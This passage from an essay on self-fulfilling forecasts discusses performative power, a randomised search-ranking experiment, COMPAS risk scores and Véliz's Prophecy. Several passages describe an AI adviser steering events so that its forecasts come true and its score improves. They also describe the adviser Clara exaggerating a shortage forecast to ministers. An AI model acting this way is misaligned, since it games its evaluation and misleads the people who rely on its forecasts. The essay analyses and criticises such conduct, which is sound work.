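But a tendency to give extreme forecasts is weak evidence of influence on its own. Forecasters give more extreme probabilities when they know more, and overconfident ones exaggerate even when they have no influence, as Brier's rain forecasters did. Comparing sealed forecasts with ones that people read helps to separate these cases, because an adviser with self-fulfilling influence looks more accurate when people read the forecasts, while an overconfident adviser with no influence misses by the same amount either way. The check for extremes would not detect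 Ben's influence, because his forecasts of 90% come true 90% of the time.

All these comparisons are easier to interpret if clients record what they did about each forecast. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *When AI Predicts Your Future, It Can Help Make That Future Happen* describes a hypothetical company whose model predicts that an employee will resign. Her managers take her off a training programme and stop considering her for promotion, and months later she leaves. If the company records only the forecast and the resignation, the model gets credit for a correct prediction. The article recommends also recording what the company did in between.

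### Measuring the power to steer

"Performative power" is a measure of how much a firm could change people's behaviour or circumstances through its algorithms. Hardt and colleagues define it as

*P* = max over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))].

Here *f* is an action the firm could take, such as publishing a particular forecast, and *u* is a person it might affect. *z*(*u*) is that person's current data, *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) is what the data would be if the firm took the action, and "dist" is the distance between the two. The firm's performative power is the largest average change that any of its available actions could cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, for a traffic service, performative power measures how much the service could alter traffic by changing its published predictions.

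If a shortage would leave every driver without petrol, and Ben's forecast raises the chance of a shortage from 50% to 90%, his performative power is at least 0.4. It could be higher, because another forecast might have a larger effect. An investigator can therefore establish a minimum by measuring the effect of one action, without knowing what the firm wants or how its algorithm works. This is useful when nobody can infer an AI adviser's aims from its forecasts. But measuring power shows only what an adviser could do, not whether it is doing it deliberately.

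Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little accuracy by steering, and does almost as well by learning from existing data. They compare such a firm to a small business that must accept the market price. In their model of people who change their features to get a better result from an algorithm, a monopoly can have a lot of performative power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. If people can get an equally good service elsewhere, two competing firms may be enough to reduce that power to zero.

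This gives some reason to prefer several advisers to one. But the model covers people who adapt to a firm whose service they want, so the result may not hold for public forecasts. Depositors who read two competing newspapers might react to both, and if both predicted a bank run, the competition wouldn't protect the bank.

### The online-search experiment

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much search engines can redirect clicks by rearranging results. The question came from a European competition case against Google, which had moved rival shopping-comparison services down its search results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for this in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024.

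The researchers couldn't change Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension called Powermeter that changed what users saw. Each time a participant searched, the extension randomly left the results alone, swapped the first result with the second or third, or changed the display of ads and shopping boxes. More than 80 people used it in their everyday searches for five months, producing data on about 57,000 queries.

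When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, clicks on that result fell by 42%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. Combining a lower ranking with ads or shopping boxes cut them by 66%, averaged over queries where Google naturally shows such elements. The effects on Bing seemed even larger but were less certain, because the participants used it less.

The order of the results affected clicks, so people weren't clicking only on what they already wanted. Suppose a search engine predicts that one page will get the most clicks and therefore puts it first. If the page gets 40 clicks in every 100 searches, the 42% drop implies that it would have got only about 23 in second place. The engine's prediction would look accurate partly because the top position attracts clicks.

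The experiment is good evidence that ranking has a strong causal effect, since the extension assigned the arrangements at random. It doesn't show how strongly people would follow an AI adviser on more important decisions. Clicking on a link is quick and free, and about 80 volunteers may not represent all users. The method could probably be adapted to AI forecasts, since a browser extension could hide a forecast from randomly chosen readers, or change the order in which they see several advisers' forecasts, without the developer's cooperation.

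### Developers' duties

An adviser with this much influence can cause harm without anyone accepting responsibility. King and Mertens explain how this happens when one team makes predictions and another acts on them. The forecasters can say that they were only predicting the event, and the clients can say that they were only preparing for what the forecasters expected. Both treat the event as fixed, although they are changing it together.

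Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that a system whose predictions shape the world creates new responsibilities for developers, users, regulators and policy-makers. They complain that AI ethics researchers have focused much more on bias and discrimination than on this problem, and call on them to take it up.

*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2024) had already set out some of these duties for criminal justice. Its main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In an invented case, a program rates an 18-year-old with no criminal record as high risk, and a judge sends him to prison instead of giving him probation. He joins a gang there for protection and kills a man within six months of his release. The forecast comes true, but perhaps only because he was sent to prison.

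They also show how such a program can learn an irrelevant feature. Suppose 50% of defendants reoffend after prison and 30% after probation, regardless of hair colour. If judges imprison 80% of defendants with blue hair and 20% of the rest, 46% of the blue-haired group will reoffend, compared with 34% of the others. Hair colour then predicts reoffending in the overall records, but not among people who received the same sentence.

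Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers to provide a separate forecast for each possible sentence and to answer for any harm that results if they don't. They want judges to consider those forecasts, and courts to demand an audit of how a program influences outcomes before they use it. They also want defendants to be able to challenge a sentence on the grounds that the forecast might fulfil itself.

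Khosrowi and van Basshuysen discuss the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court cited his COMPAS score when it ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The court later said that it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court also needed to ask what it would have done if the score had been different. If a low score would have led to a shorter sentence, the score could still have influenced the outcome.

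One objection is that these duties might cost so much that courts would lose a useful tool. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen don't propose a ban in the meantime, because judges' own predictions can also fulfil themselves and may be harder to examine. That is reasonable, but without a ban the duties depend on somebody being willing to pay for the audits. Separate forecasts would also be hard to base on court records, since judges rarely assign sentences at random.

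### Prediction as power

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a broader criticism in her book *Prophecy* (April 2026), arguing that predictions about people are often attempts to control them. The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets* summarises her view of a prediction as "a command disguised as a description". For example, when a technology executive says AI will soon do everyone's job, companies may buy the executive's product and reorganise around it, which helps make the prediction come true.

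Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms* retells a story about Louis XI of France that shows how hard it is to judge a successful prophet. The king's astrologer predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week, and she did. Louis thought the astrologer either had murdered her to prove himself right or could see the future, and was dangerous in either case. He planned to have the astrologer thrown out of a window, but first asked him to predict when his own death would come. "Three days before Your Majesty," the astrologer answered. Louis let him live, so the second prediction saved the astrologer's life whether or not it was accurate.

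Véliz goes further and claims that predictions about people become more accurate because someone is determining what they will do. Her extreme example is a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow are easy to forecast. Her claim fits Ben and Captain Deployment, but it is too strong as a general rule. The Wisconsin dropout system ranked students fairly well by their chance of graduating, yet its labels had little measurable effect on whether they did. A forecaster can also learn more about people it never influences, and sealed forecasts would show this.

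El Español's *¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (2026) calls Véliz's comparison of AI with ancient oracles ambitious but debatable. The reviewer thinks her riskiest claim is that basing tools on science doesn't change the underlying problem, and that asking ChatGPT for a forecast therefore differs from reading a horoscope only in degree. Véliz does welcome the progress that statistics brought to weather forecasting and epidemiology. When a forecast can't influence the outcome, accuracy should distinguish those sciences from astrology. Her comparison works better for forecasts that people follow.

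In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) also suggests asking who is making a prediction, what evidence it rests on and who benefits if people believe it. A client should ask whether Ben owns petrol stations. But the answer wouldn't settle whether his forecast is right, since people with a financial interest sometimes know the most, and an adviser with no outside interest could still steer events to improve its score.

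### Advisers who aim at good outcomes

If an adviser can't avoid influencing events, one view is that it should openly aim for good outcomes. *Performative Paternalism* gives the example of a prominent economist who makes a bank run more likely by publicly saying that one is likely. An economist who cares about depositors might reasonably keep quiet or choose a more reassuring forecast. On this view, it would be irresponsible to publish a damaging forecast merely because it will turn out to be correct.

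Clara acted on something like this view when she told the ministers 80%. She got a good result, but if the ministers found out she had exaggerated, they might discount her next warning even if it was accurate. She also decided for them that preventing a shortage was worth using the reserves. If the country later needed those reserves for a worse emergency, her exaggeration could have led the ministers into a mistake that an honest forecast would have helped them avoid. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen leave open whether anyone should promote self-fulfilling predictions with good effects, and say the question needs a wider ethical and legal debate.

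Being open about the aim would remove the deception, but King and Mertens argue that a fully informed group can't deliberately use a self-fulfilling prediction as a genuine prediction. If everyone knows that an economist says "there won't be a run" only to prevent one, the statement is no longer evidence about the bank. It may still help depositors coordinate, as a proposal or a reassurance, since each of them is safer if the others stay calm.

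An adviser can forecast honestly and still pursue good outcomes by keeping forecasts separate from recommendations. Clara could forecast a 50% chance of a shortage if the ministers do nothing and a 20% chance if they release reserves, then recommend releasing them and explain why. The ministers could reject her recommendation because they value the reserves more than she does, and still use her forecasts.
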